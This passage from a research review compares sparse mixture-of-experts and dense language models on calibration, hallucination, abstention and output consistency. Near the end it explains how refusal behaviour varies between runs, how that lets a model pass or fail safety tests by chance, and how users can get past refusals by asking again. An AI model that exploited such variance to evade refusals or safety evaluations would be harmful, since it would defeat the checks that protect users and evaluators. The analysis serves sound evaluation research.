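| TriviaQA with documents | 72.7% | 83.1% | 0.158 | 0.124 | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Average | 78.2% | 85.4% | 0.163 | 0.116 | 0.806 | 0.810 |

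The sparse model has a lower average ECE than the dense model, and their AUROCs are almost equal. But the sparse model is also more accurate on most tasks, and on every task the more accurate model has the lower ECE. This includes AG News, the only task where the dense model is more accurate.

A model that gives every answer 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. Both models are fairly close to this, with an average ECE that is 75% of the average error rate for the dense model and 79% for the sparse model. The sparse model's lower ECE therefore seems to come from making fewer mistakes rather than from giving its wrong answers lower confidence.

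Results for the study's dense models support the same conclusion. From Gemma 3 4B to Gemma 3 12B, average accuracy rises from 72.1% to 81.7% and ECE falls from 0.256 to 0.159. This fall is larger than the ECE difference between the dense and sparse Qwen3 models, and it occurs without a change of architecture. Qwen3-4B and GLM-4 9B are both dense and have average accuracies within one percentage point of each other, but their ECEs are 0.163 and 0.111. That difference is also larger than the one between the two Qwen3 models.

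In the study's closest approximation to a matched comparison, the sparse Qwen3-30B scored 73.0% on TriviaQA without documents and the dense Gemma 3 12B scored 72.0%. The sparse model had the lower ECE (0.181 against 0.231) and the higher AUROC (0.859 against 0.814). This is mildly encouraging for sparse models, but the two models come from different developers and had different post-training, which could easily account for these differences.

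Even the tie in discrimination depends on how researchers measure confidence. Xie and colleagues also report results using raw token probabilities, which give an average AUROC of 0.755 for the dense Qwen3 model and 0.799 for the sparse one. Dividing each answer's probability by the total for all permitted answers reduces the sparse model's lead from 0.044 to 0.004.

The two Qwen3 models differ so much in accuracy because they have roughly equal active parameters. Running the same test on Qwen3-14B, the closer match in capability, would take little work and be far more informative.

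### Post-training sharpens confidence

Xie and colleagues sorted Qwen3-4B's BoolQ answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In nine of the groups, average confidence rounded to 100%, but accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 99.7% across those nine.

One proposed cause of poor calibration is reinforcement learning. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on example answers encourage good calibration because they reward a model for giving each continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs in the training text. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well, so an answer that is only slightly better than the alternatives keeps gaining probability with each round of training, until the model gives it a probability close to 1.

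To test this, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. All three methods used the same data, from the training portions of the same benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
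| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly helped. The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both versions have a lower ECE than the released model, which Xie and colleagues attribute to their higher accuracy. Only DPO's lower AUROC supports the abstract's claim. The released model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair sharpened confidence than that reinforcement learning caused the sharpening.

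The team trained only the dense model, so the same post-training might sharpen a sparse model by a different amount. The two released models have similar ratios of ECE to error rate, so there is no sign of a large difference.

### Older evidence that favours sparse models

Few other calibration results cover both sparse and dense models from one family. The most interesting, described by Fedus and colleagues in 2022, comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks written by many contributors. The sparse models were as well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as dense models that used ten times as much computation, but they only matched the task performance of dense models that used about twice as much.

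If the twofold figure also refers to compute, a sparse model would perform as well as a dense model with twice its compute and be as well calibrated as one with ten times its compute. Calibration improved with size in both architectures, so the sparse model would be better calibrated than a dense model that performs equally well. This is the strongest evidence of a real difference at matched capability.

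The calibration advantage of sparse models in the BIG-bench results may no longer hold for the models that people use. Those results predate the routine use of reinforcement learning at the end of training, which could make both architectures more confident and remove most of the difference between them. Repeating the comparison on the Qwen3 base models would show whether the advantage still exists before post-training.

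### Which questions count

A model can also show what it knows by choosing when to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models from many developers on 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt told each model that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. A grader then sorted the responses into correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). The two main reliability measures were

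$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad\qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In the launch results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%.

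Among open-weight models, accuracy rose with size but hallucination rates did not reliably fall. Jackson and colleagues plot these models against "parameters" without saying whether they mean total or active parameters. The two counts differ greatly for a model like gpt-oss-120b, which stores 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion per token. If they mean total parameters, the rise in accuracy agrees with the finding that factual recall follows total parameters.

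Several of the models that did well for their size or general ability are dense. Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 scored higher on the index than others of similar size, and Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is sparse and more capable. These comparisons don't show that density was the cause, because the models differ in other ways. Both Nemotron models come from NVIDIA and may share a post-training method that encourages abstention. Kimi K2 Thinking is a reasoning model released more than a year after Llama 3.1 405B.

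The choice of hallucination rate can also decide which of two models looks better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sparse model and a dense one are equal in reasoning but the sparse one knows more facts, and both take the same 100-question test:

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 24 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 16 | 30 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 24% | 30% |
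| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 29% | 43% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 50% |

The sparse model looks more reliable when wrong answers are measured as a share of all questions or of attempted questions, but less reliable on the rate Jackson and colleagues use. A user who wants few false statements might reasonably prefer the sparse model. But the dense model is better at declining to answer when it doesn't know, which is closer to what self-knowledge means.

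The Jackson rate isn't entirely fair to the sparse model either, because the 40 questions it missed are probably more obscure, on average, than the 60 the dense model missed. A better comparison would use only the questions both models missed.

### Invented concepts

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask questions that have no right answer. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created about 62,000 non-existent concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. They count every reply that does not abstain as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate is a share of all questions and does not depend on factual accuracy.

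They tested five Qwen3 models, all of them dense. Averaged over the four types of question and over both technical terms and named entities, the hallucination rates were:

| Dense Qwen3 model | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination rate | 21.4% | 13.2% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 18.3% |

The rate falls steadily up to 14B and then more than doubles at 32B. The jump coincides with a change in post-training, since the Qwen Team distilled the models up to 14B from larger ones but not the 32B model. Llama shows a similar rise, from 8.2% at 8B to 21.7% at 70B, but the two models come from different releases (3.1 and 3.3).

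Because of this reversal, a sparse Qwen3 model's hallucination rate doesn't correspond to a single dense model size. If the sparse model hallucinated 10% of the time, it would match a dense model between 4B and 8B and another between 14B and 32B. Whether it looked better or worse would depend largely on which dense model an evaluator matched it with on capability.

The only sparse open-weight model in the study, gpt-oss-20b, has no dense sibling. It averaged 48.7% at its low reasoning setting and 35.6% at medium, far above any Qwen3 model. But the dense reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 46.6% and the dense Gemma 3 12B averaged 71.4%, so sparsity isn't needed to explain gpt-oss-20b's result.

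A low rate on invented concepts can also come from general caution. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured abstention on both unanswerable and answerable questions in nine models. The dense Qwen3-8B abstained on all the unanswerable questions but also on 36% of the answerable ones. The newer Qwen3.5-9B, also dense, abstained on 92% of the unanswerable questions and only 6% of the answerable ones, which shows much better self-knowledge.

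Meng and colleagues warn against reading high abstention on the unanswerable questions as proof of self-knowledge. A simple classifier that saw only the wording of the questions could separate the unanswerable ones from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, so a model might abstain because a question looks artificial.

### A pair that reads documents

One study, Roig's *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2025), includes sparse and dense models from the same family, though it tests how well they read supplied documents rather than what they have stored. Roig gave the models sets of synthetic leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Some questions were about people who do not appear in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out. Any specific answer to these questions counts as a fabrication.

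| Length of documents (tokens) | Fabrication, dense Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Fabrication, sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Accuracy on facts in one document, dense | Accuracy on facts in one document, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.2% | 45.5% | 86.6% | 82.3% |
| 128,000 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 75.0% | 82.7% |
| 200,000 | 33.0% | 43.6% | 54.3% | 75.1% |

The sparse model fabricated more at every length. The comparison at 32,000 tokens is one of the better-matched ones available, because the two models were fairly close in accuracy on facts that a single document contains. At the longer lengths, the dense model missed more of the real facts, so its lower fabrication rate may partly reflect a tendency to find nothing.

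The evidence is still weak. The figures come from about 11, 30 and 55 trick questions respectively, with eight runs of each. Another version of the dense 4B model fabricated 54.5% of the time at 32,000 tokens, so two versions of one dense model differ by more than the related dense and sparse models do. Qwen3-Next-80B, a sparse model that also uses about 3 billion parameters per token, fabricated only 9.6% of the time at 128,000 tokens.

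IBM's Granite 4 models differ in the same direction, but by more. At 128,000 tokens, the sparse Tiny version fabricated 96.3% of the time and the dense Micro version 45.0%. But Micro found only a quarter of the facts in single documents, so many of its correct "unknown" replies may only reflect a failure to find anything. GLM-4.5, which is also sparse, had the lowest fabrication rates in Roig's main tests, so sparse models had both the best and the worst records.

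### Does extra memory move the boundary?

Because recall follows total parameters, a sparse model should store more facts than a dense model of equal reasoning ability, which might affect its self-knowledge. Bojie Li also found that MoEs answer about 2 to 4 percentage points more questions correctly than dense models of the same total size. Combined with the slope of his fitted lines, this implies that Qwen3-30B-A3B would score roughly 7 to 9 points higher on his questions than Qwen3-14B.

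The sparse model's boundary between known and unknown facts would then lie among more obscure facts. That alone wouldn't make the model worse at recognising the boundary, but a model learns obscure facts from only a few mentions, so it may recall them only partially. It might remember that a person was a chemist but not where they worked, and be more likely to guess than a model that had stored nothing about them. And if a model's ability to judge its own recall depends on computation per token, the sparse model would have more facts to judge but no more capacity to judge them.

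This hypothesis is untested, because none of the studies above compares sparse and dense siblings with equal reasoning ability on facts of varying obscurity. The closest results, from Xie and colleagues, conflict. On TriviaQA without documents, which relies on stored facts, the sparse Qwen3 model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the dense model did (AUROC 0.859 against 0.829), but it did worse with documents (0.835 against 0.863).

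One could test this directly by asking the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-14B the same questions, grouped by how often each fact appears in ordinary text, and allowing both models to abstain. The test would then compare groups on which the two models are equally accurate. For example, if the sparse model answers 30% of questions about very rare facts correctly and the dense model answers 30% of those about moderately rare facts correctly, the hypothesis predicts that the sparse model will guess more often on the very rare facts than the dense model will on the moderately rare ones.

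### Drawing uncertainty from the router

Sparse models also have a router, which dense models lack and which might supply a measure of uncertainty. A standard router gives each expert a single score, with no indication of how reliable that score is. Bayesian routing replaces the score with a probability distribution over possible scores.

In the master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Imperial College London, 2025), Albus Yizhuo Li tried six versions on Granite-3.1 3B, a small IBM model. For each token, the model uses about 800 million of its 3.3 billion parameters and runs eight of the 40 experts in each layer. Some versions vary the router's weights, some vary its scores, and one varies the final choice of experts.

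The version with the best calibration works on the scores:

1. A small extra network reads the token's vector and predicts an average score for each expert, along with how much each score might vary and which scores tend to vary together.
2. The router draws many sets of scores from this distribution.
3. It turns each set into probabilities with a softmax and averages them.
4. It picks the experts with the highest average probabilities.

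The total variance of the scores also measures uncertainty about the token. The predicted scores should vary more for a token unlike anything in the training data.

Albus Li first fine-tuned the model with its ordinary router, to provide a fair baseline, and then trained the Bayesian routers from that point. He changed only the layers where a little random noise altered the choice of experts most. The results on four sets of multiple-choice questions were:

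| Questions | Accuracy, ordinary router | Accuracy, Bayesian router | ECE, ordinary router | ECE, Bayesian router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 74.6% | 74.0% | 0.252 | 0.015 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.2% | 88.0% | 0.201 | 0.012 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 85.0% | 88.4% | 0.223 | 0.013 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 55.0% | 49.4% | 0.183 | 0.022 |

These large improvements in calibration require about 1% more computation. Accuracy on the medical questions fell by more than five points, although the thesis concludes that accuracy did not suffer. The model with the ordinary router must also have been underconfident on some ARC-Challenge and SciQ questions, because its ECE on both is higher than its error rate. Overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate, since confidence can't exceed 100%.

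The Bayesian router also helped to detect unfamiliar questions. Albus Li trained the model on OpenBookQA and used the spread of its output probabilities to distinguish OpenBookQA questions from medical ones. The router raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.853 on this task, but only from 0.611 to 0.613 when the unfamiliar questions were easy school science. This ability is limited, since a model can recognise a medical question without being able to tell whether its answer is correct.

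Later work suggests that the gains in calibration are not limited to one model. *Variational Routing* (2026) covers three MoE models. On one dataset, a router that tracks how the scores vary together had ECEs of 0.013, 0.023 and 0.016, compared with 0.019, 0.095 and 0.095 for a simpler version that treats the scores as independent. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) reports ECEs of 0.030 and 0.072 on two reasoning tests with Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, using a different method that needs no extra parameters.

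Albus Li argues that unstable routing is a major cause of overconfidence in sparse models. The experiments don't establish this, because they include no dense model and no method that makes the final probabilities less extreme without changing the router. The simplest such method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's output scores by one constant, which lowers confidence without changing the chosen answer. It might have removed much of this error. Xie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to cut the ECE of Qwen3-4B, a dense model with no router, from 0.163 to 0.034.

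## Do sparse models give less consistent answers?

A model can be inconsistent in three ways. It may reply differently to the same prompt even when it always picks the most probable next token. It may reply differently to the same prompt when it picks tokens at random, as chatbots usually do. Or it may change its answer when someone rewords the question. These inconsistencies have different causes, so a sparse model could be less consistent than a dense one in one of these ways but not in the others.

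The temperature setting controls how randomly the next token is chosen, and a lower temperature favours the most probable token more strongly. At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, which researchers call greedy decoding. The same prompt should then always produce the same reply, but in practice the replies often differ.

### Why replies vary at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. A computer that keeps three digits rounds 1.20 + 0.004 back to 1.20, so adding 0.004 four times changes nothing. If it adds the four small numbers together first, it gets 0.016, and 1.20 + 0.016 rounds to 1.22. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two to three decimal digits.

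According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the order of addition changes mainly because servers process many users' requests together in batches of varying size. When a batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several processor cores to keep them busy, which changes the order. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't control how many other people are using the server.

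The company asked the sparse model Qwen3-235B-A22B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. A sparse model can therefore give repeatable answers, though it runs more slowly. The company didn't put the same question to a dense model, so this test can't show whether sparse models are less consistent than dense ones.

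Dense models' answers also vary. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran three dense models with two software libraries that calculate attention by the same formula but in a different order. At temperature zero, switching libraries changed the reply to 55% of arithmetic questions for Qwen3-8B, 43% for Mistral-7B and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Verma reran Qwen3-8B with the same library, under 1% of replies changed.

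### How a router can amplify rounding

In a sparse model, a rounding error can also change which experts run. Suppose that in the made-up layer with four experts, C scores 2.20 and A scores 1.21. D's score is the sum in the example above, so it is 1.20 or 1.22 depending on the order of addition. The layer runs C and A if D scores 1.20, but C and D if D scores 1.22.

If the first entries of the three experts' outputs are 4.0 for C, −1.0 for A and 3.0 for D, the first entry of the layer's output is 2.65 when C runs with A and 3.73 when C runs with D. If A had run both times, raising its score from 1.20 to 1.22 would have changed the entry only from 2.66 to 2.64. A dense layer has no such cutoff, so a tiny change in its input normally causes a tiny change in its output.

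The altered vector passes to later layers, whose routers may also switch experts. The text changes only if the two most probable next tokens are close enough in probability to swap places. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and the replies can become very different.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured this amplification in two models from the same family. Reinforcement learning systems often use one program to generate text and another to train on it, and the two programs round differently. The team had the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the first program, then calculated the probability of each token again in the second. They also measured the difference for the dense Qwen3-8B. Their measure was

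$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(r_t - 1 - \ln r_t\right)$$

where $T$ is the set of generated tokens, about 20 million for the sparse model, and $r_t$ is the second program's probability for token $t$ divided by the first program's. If the programs agree exactly, $D$ is zero. A token whose probability is 5% higher in the second program contributes 0.0012 to the average, and one whose probability doubles contributes 0.31.

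$D$ was 0.00154 for the sparse model and 0.00064 for the dense one. Tokens whose probability more than doubled or halved were about ten times as common in the sparse model. About 10% of the sparse model's routing choices differed between the programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

The team then made the second program reuse the experts that the first had chosen. This reduced $D$ to 0.00075, removing nearly nine tenths of the gap between the sparse and dense models. Because the test changes only the routing, the result is good evidence that switching between experts causes most of the sparse model's extra variation. But two different programs probably disagree more than two runs of the same program, and the team measured token probabilities rather than final answers. The dense model is also less capable than the sparse one.

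Storing weights at lower precision can change routing even more. Verma compared Qwen3-30B-A3B at 16 bits per weight with a 4-bit version that left the router's weights unchanged. The top-ranked expert differed in 31% of routing choices, and the full set of eight differed in 87%. The router's choices changed because it received slightly different vectors from earlier layers. Anyone who tests a 4-bit sparse model is therefore usually testing a different combination of experts from the original's.

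### The same prompt in different batches

Verma also counted how many different replies a model gave to one prompt at temperature zero in five situations: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. The highest possible count is five. Verma ran the set five times for each model:

| Model | Architecture | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
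| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sparse | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sparse | 3 to 4 (average 3.8) |

In an earlier single set, the sparse Qwen3 model gave four distinct replies and Qwen3-8B gave two, but the difference disappeared when Verma repeated the test. Verma warns that the rows are not matched, because the models differ in size and family and the tests differed in prompt and software. Verma also didn't record which experts ran, so the test can't show that routing caused any of the changes.

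The most relevant rows are Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are close in capability and have the same count. One prompt is far too few to establish that they are equally consistent, but these results show no sign of a difference at matched capability. The higher count for gpt-oss-20b could come from any difference between it and the Qwen3 models.

Replies can differ in wording but give the same answer. In another test, Verma turned on prefix caching, which saves time by reusing calculations for text that several prompts share. In three dense models, this changed between 34% and 47% of replies to arithmetic questions, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Between 1% and 2% of answers went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. Verma did not repeat this test on a sparse model, so it is unclear whether the extra variation in sparse models changes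 their answers or only their wording.

### Changing only the order of addition

Each layer of a sparse model adds together the outputs of the chosen experts, a step that dense models lack. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, tested how much the order of addition can matter. The test model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, runs six experts per token plus a shared one, and six outputs can be added in 720 orders. Zhu stopped the model at one layer while it was processing one token, kept the experts and their outputs fixed, and changed only how the software added them.

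When the software rounded the running total to BF16 after every addition, the 720 orders gave 720 slightly different results. These led to 10 different eight-token continuations of the prompt "why the sheep". Rounding each expert's output as well gave 11 continuations.

Zhu used this second method on a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend called yesterday". Swapping the first two outputs makes no difference, which leaves 360 distinct orders. With 202 of these orders, the model wrote that the friend's company was laying people off. With 113 it wrote that the company was hiring, and with the other 45 it wrote neither. These are counts of possible orders, and real hardware may never use most of them.

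Another run shows how such a change can spread. Zhu changed the order of addition in every layer and compared the run with a normal one. In one early layer, expert 143 replaced expert 225, while the other five experts stayed the same. The first four tokens of the reply also stayed the same, but the reply then described sheep as "not in the pen" instead of "not in the fold". Zhu did not repeat the run with the original experts held in place, so the swap may not have caused the change in wording.

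The continuation changed within 8 tokens for 12 of 50 prompts, within 16 tokens for 24, and within 32 tokens for 36. Zhu picked the order with the largest numerical effect for each prompt, so these rates are close to a worst case.

The problem also has a simple fix. When the software rounded each expert's output to BF16 but kept the running total at 32 bits, the order of addition had no effect in any of 192 runs. The model's software normally works this way. The experiment therefore shows that a rounding difference in one layer can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but not that this happens often in use. It tested one model on one processor, with no dense model for comparison.

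### Training the same model twice

Rounding differences can also build up during training. Developers split the work among many processors, and how they split it (the layout) affects the order in which numbers are added. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small models under different layouts with the same starting weights and data. The main sparse model had about 25 million parameters and used 10 million per token. The dense model also used 10 million per token.

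Xin measured how much the finished models' predictions differed, then divided this by the difference between two models trained from different random starting weights. A value of 1 means that changing the layout affects predictions as much as changing the starting weights.

| Precision | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 16-bit | 0.81 | 0.58 |

At 32 bits, two sparse models trained under different layouts agreed on the most probable next token 69% of the time, compared with 86% for two dense models. The layout had no clear effect on how well either kind of model predicted text.

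Xin traced the divergence to near-ties in the router. Early in training, almost every routing choice that changed was one where the last expert chosen and the first left out had nearly equal scores. Each change sent a token to a different expert, which then learned from it, so the models grew further apart.

Near-ties became more common with more and smaller experts, rising from 2.7% of early routing choices with eight experts to 23.3% with 64. But the final predictions differed by about the same amount in both cases. Xin suggests that many small experts are largely interchangeable, so sending a token to a different one often gives a similar result. If this also holds in large models, the fine-grained designs that are now common may switch experts often without making answers much less consistent.

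When a study compares a single sparse model with a single dense one, some of the difference may come from chance variation in training, and at equal precision the sparse model appears more susceptible to it. But this gap in susceptibility is much smaller at 16 bits than at 32, and large developers mostly train at 16 bits or fewer. Xin's largest model had 117 million parameters, all the models trained on only 20 million tokens, and the study didn't measure any safety behaviour.

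### Random sampling

Random sampling might make matters worse for sparse models if their routing adds to the variation. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, looked for this effect in 9,360 replies from three models. The sparse Mixtral 8x7B and the dense Qwen2.5-3B had both had instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The sparse OLMoE-7B was a base model without it. Each answered 240 short arithmetic problems once at temperature zero and four times at each of three higher temperatures:

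| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (sparse, tuned) | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (dense, tuned) | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| OLMoE-7B (sparse, base) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |

At a higher temperature, the accuracy of both tuned models barely changed, while OLMoE's fell by about a third. Grover concludes that instruction tuning, rather than sparsity, determines how well a model keeps its accuracy as temperature rises. Mixtral's result does show that a sparse model's accuracy can stay steady. But Grover tested no dense base model, so OLMoE's decline could come from its lack of instruction tuning, its sparsity or both.

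The models also come from three families and differ in size. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters per token, Qwen2.5-3B about 3 billion and OLMoE about 1 billion. Grover ran both sparse models with 4-bit weights and the dense one at full precision. Verma's comparison shows that 4-bit weights can change most of a sparse model's routing choices.

Accuracy is very low for all three models, which leaves little room to see a decline. OLMoE's drop is about five questions out of 240. The scoring method may also have hurt OLMoE, because it counted the first whole number in each reply as the answer. The prompt required just a number, but OLMoE almost never gave one alone, so a reply that showed its working before reaching the right answer could count as wrong.

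Stable accuracy also doesn't guarantee stable answers. A model could get 30% of the questions right on every run, but a different 30% each time. Grover measured how much total accuracy varied between runs, not how often a model repeated its answer to the same question, so the study can't show whether Mixtral and Qwen2.5-3B give equally consistent answers.

### Rewordings

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how consistently a sparse model and a dense model from the same family answer reworded questions. Inconsistent answers are common in other models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of benchmark questions when researchers paraphrased them.

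Theory doesn't settle which architecture should answer more consistently. A rewording changes the input far more than rounding does, and routers respond even to small changes. *Variational Routing* added random noise to the vectors entering a sparse model and measured the overlap between the experts chosen before and after, where 1 means the same set. The overlap was 0.94 with very slight noise and 0.53 with noise ten times as strong. However, *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) argues mathematically that sparsity can help. If only the relevant experts run, noise that would have passed through the others never reaches the output, so a sparse model can be more robust than a dense one of the same size. That argument concerns a simplified model with specialised experts, and real experts may not specialise in this way.

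*RoParQ* (2025), a benchmark of paraphrased questions, found that larger models are generally more consistent. Qwen3-30B-A3B should therefore be about as consistent as Qwen3-32B if consistency depends on total parameters, as factual recall seems to, or about as consistent as Qwen3-4B if it depends on active parameters. But larger models aren't always more consistent, even within one family. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the dense Qwen3-14B and 3.9 points for the dense Qwen3-32B when the models answered without writing out their reasoning first.

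A test of rewordings also needs a control for ordinary variation between runs. *JudgeSense* (2026) provides one for models that grade other models' work. When Qwen3-14B judged whether texts were factually accurate, it gave the same verdict 88.8% of the time when its instructions were reworded and 93.0% of the time when they were unchanged. Ordinary variation could therefore account for more than half of the changed verdicts after rewording. If sparse models vary more between runs, a study without this control could wrongly conclude that they are more sensitive to wording.

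### Safety scores near a threshold

Inconsistency matters most for requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful prompts to four dense models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help.

At temperature zero, the share of prompts whose label changed at least once in five runs ranged from 4.9% with Gemma 3 12B to 12.0% with Qwen3-8B. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Some of these changes came from the grader, which occasionally gave different labels to identical replies. Even so, dense models seem to differ so much in stability that comparing one dense model with one sparse model would reveal little about the effect of architecture.

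Variation of this kind can decide whether a model passes a safety test. Suppose a model passes if it helps with no more than 22 of 500 harmful prompts. One model always helps with the same 20 and so always passes. Another helps with each of 40 borderline prompts half the time, independently, and refuses the rest. It also averages 20, but it will fail in about 21% of runs by helping with 23 or more. Averaging the count over five runs would cut its chance of failing to about 7%.

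The same variation can let an unsafe model pass. With 50 borderline prompts, a model would help with 25 on average, which is over the limit, but it would pass about 24% of single runs. A developer who ran the test five times and reported only the best result would have about a 75% chance of a pass. If sparse models do vary more, the test will wrongly pass or fail them more often than dense models with the same average behaviour.

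Users can exploit this variation too, by asking again. Larsen looked at the prompts that got full help from a model at least once in 20 attempts. For half of these, a user would need no more than about two attempts on average to get full help.

Software can also shift the average. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the program that ran a model moved the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, by 8.9 percentage points. Some of the differences in that study came from the programs' default settings rather than rounding. An evaluator who ran a sparse model in one program and a dense model in another could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of architecture.

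## Do sparse models refuse harmful requests and resist misleading inputs as well?

Developers mostly teach a model to refuse during post-training, but its underlying tendencies come from pretraining. Differences between sparse and dense models could arise at either stage. The cleanest evidence is about pretraining, because one team trained both kinds of model on the same text.

### Stereotypes in models trained alike

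In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) trained six dense models and four MoEs, each on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of English text. They paired the largest MoE, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, with a dense model of 6.7 billion parameters, although the MoE took about 30% more compute to train.

They ran two tests of stereotyping. The score on the first, StereoSet, is

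$$\text{score} = m \cdot \frac{\min(s,\ 100 - s)}{50}$$

where $m$ is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one, and $s$ is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A model that always prefers meaningful text and favours stereotypes exactly half the time scores 100. The second test, CrowS-Pairs, gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model favours the more stereotypical sentence, so the ideal is 50.

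The 1.1-trillion-parameter MoE and its dense partner came out about level on both tests. Sorting the models by their average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also allows a comparison at matched capability:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | StereoSet (higher is better) | CrowS-Pairs (50 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 355 million | 60.4% | 80.5 | 60.9 |
| MoE, 15 billion | 62.4% | 81.2 | 61.4 |
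| Dense, 1.3 billion | 66.8% | 82.0 | 65.1 |
| MoE, 52 billion | 68.2% | 79.7 | 63.9 |
| Dense, 2.7 billion | 69.6% | 77.9 | 63.4 |
| MoE, 207 billion | 70.7% | 77.2 | 65.5 |
| Dense, 6.7 billion | 72.2% | 76.6 | 67.0 |
| MoE, 1.1 trillion | 75.0% | 77.2 | 65.7 |

Each of the three smaller MoEs falls between two dense models in accuracy and between the same two on both bias tests. We would expect this if stereotyping depended on the training text and on capability but not on architecture. The differences are small and there is only one run per size, so the neat ordering is partly luck, but the results show no sign that sparse models absorb more bias.

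None of these models had learned to refuse anything. But Artetxe and colleagues found a reason to expect problems in later training. When they fine-tuned three of the MoEs on eight separate tasks, all three models got worse at three of the tasks.

### Harmful requests after light tuning

That weakness in fine-tuning was one motive for Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-RBench*, to compare the reliability of sparse and dense models after fine-tuning. They used three families of sparse model:

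| Sparse models | Active parameters | Dense partners | How closely related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-base | 220 million | T5-base | Same pretraining data and compute per token |
| MoLM | 350 or 700 million | Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B | Similar pretraining data |
| LLaMA-MoE | 3 or 3.5 billion | OpenLLaMA-3B | Different origins |

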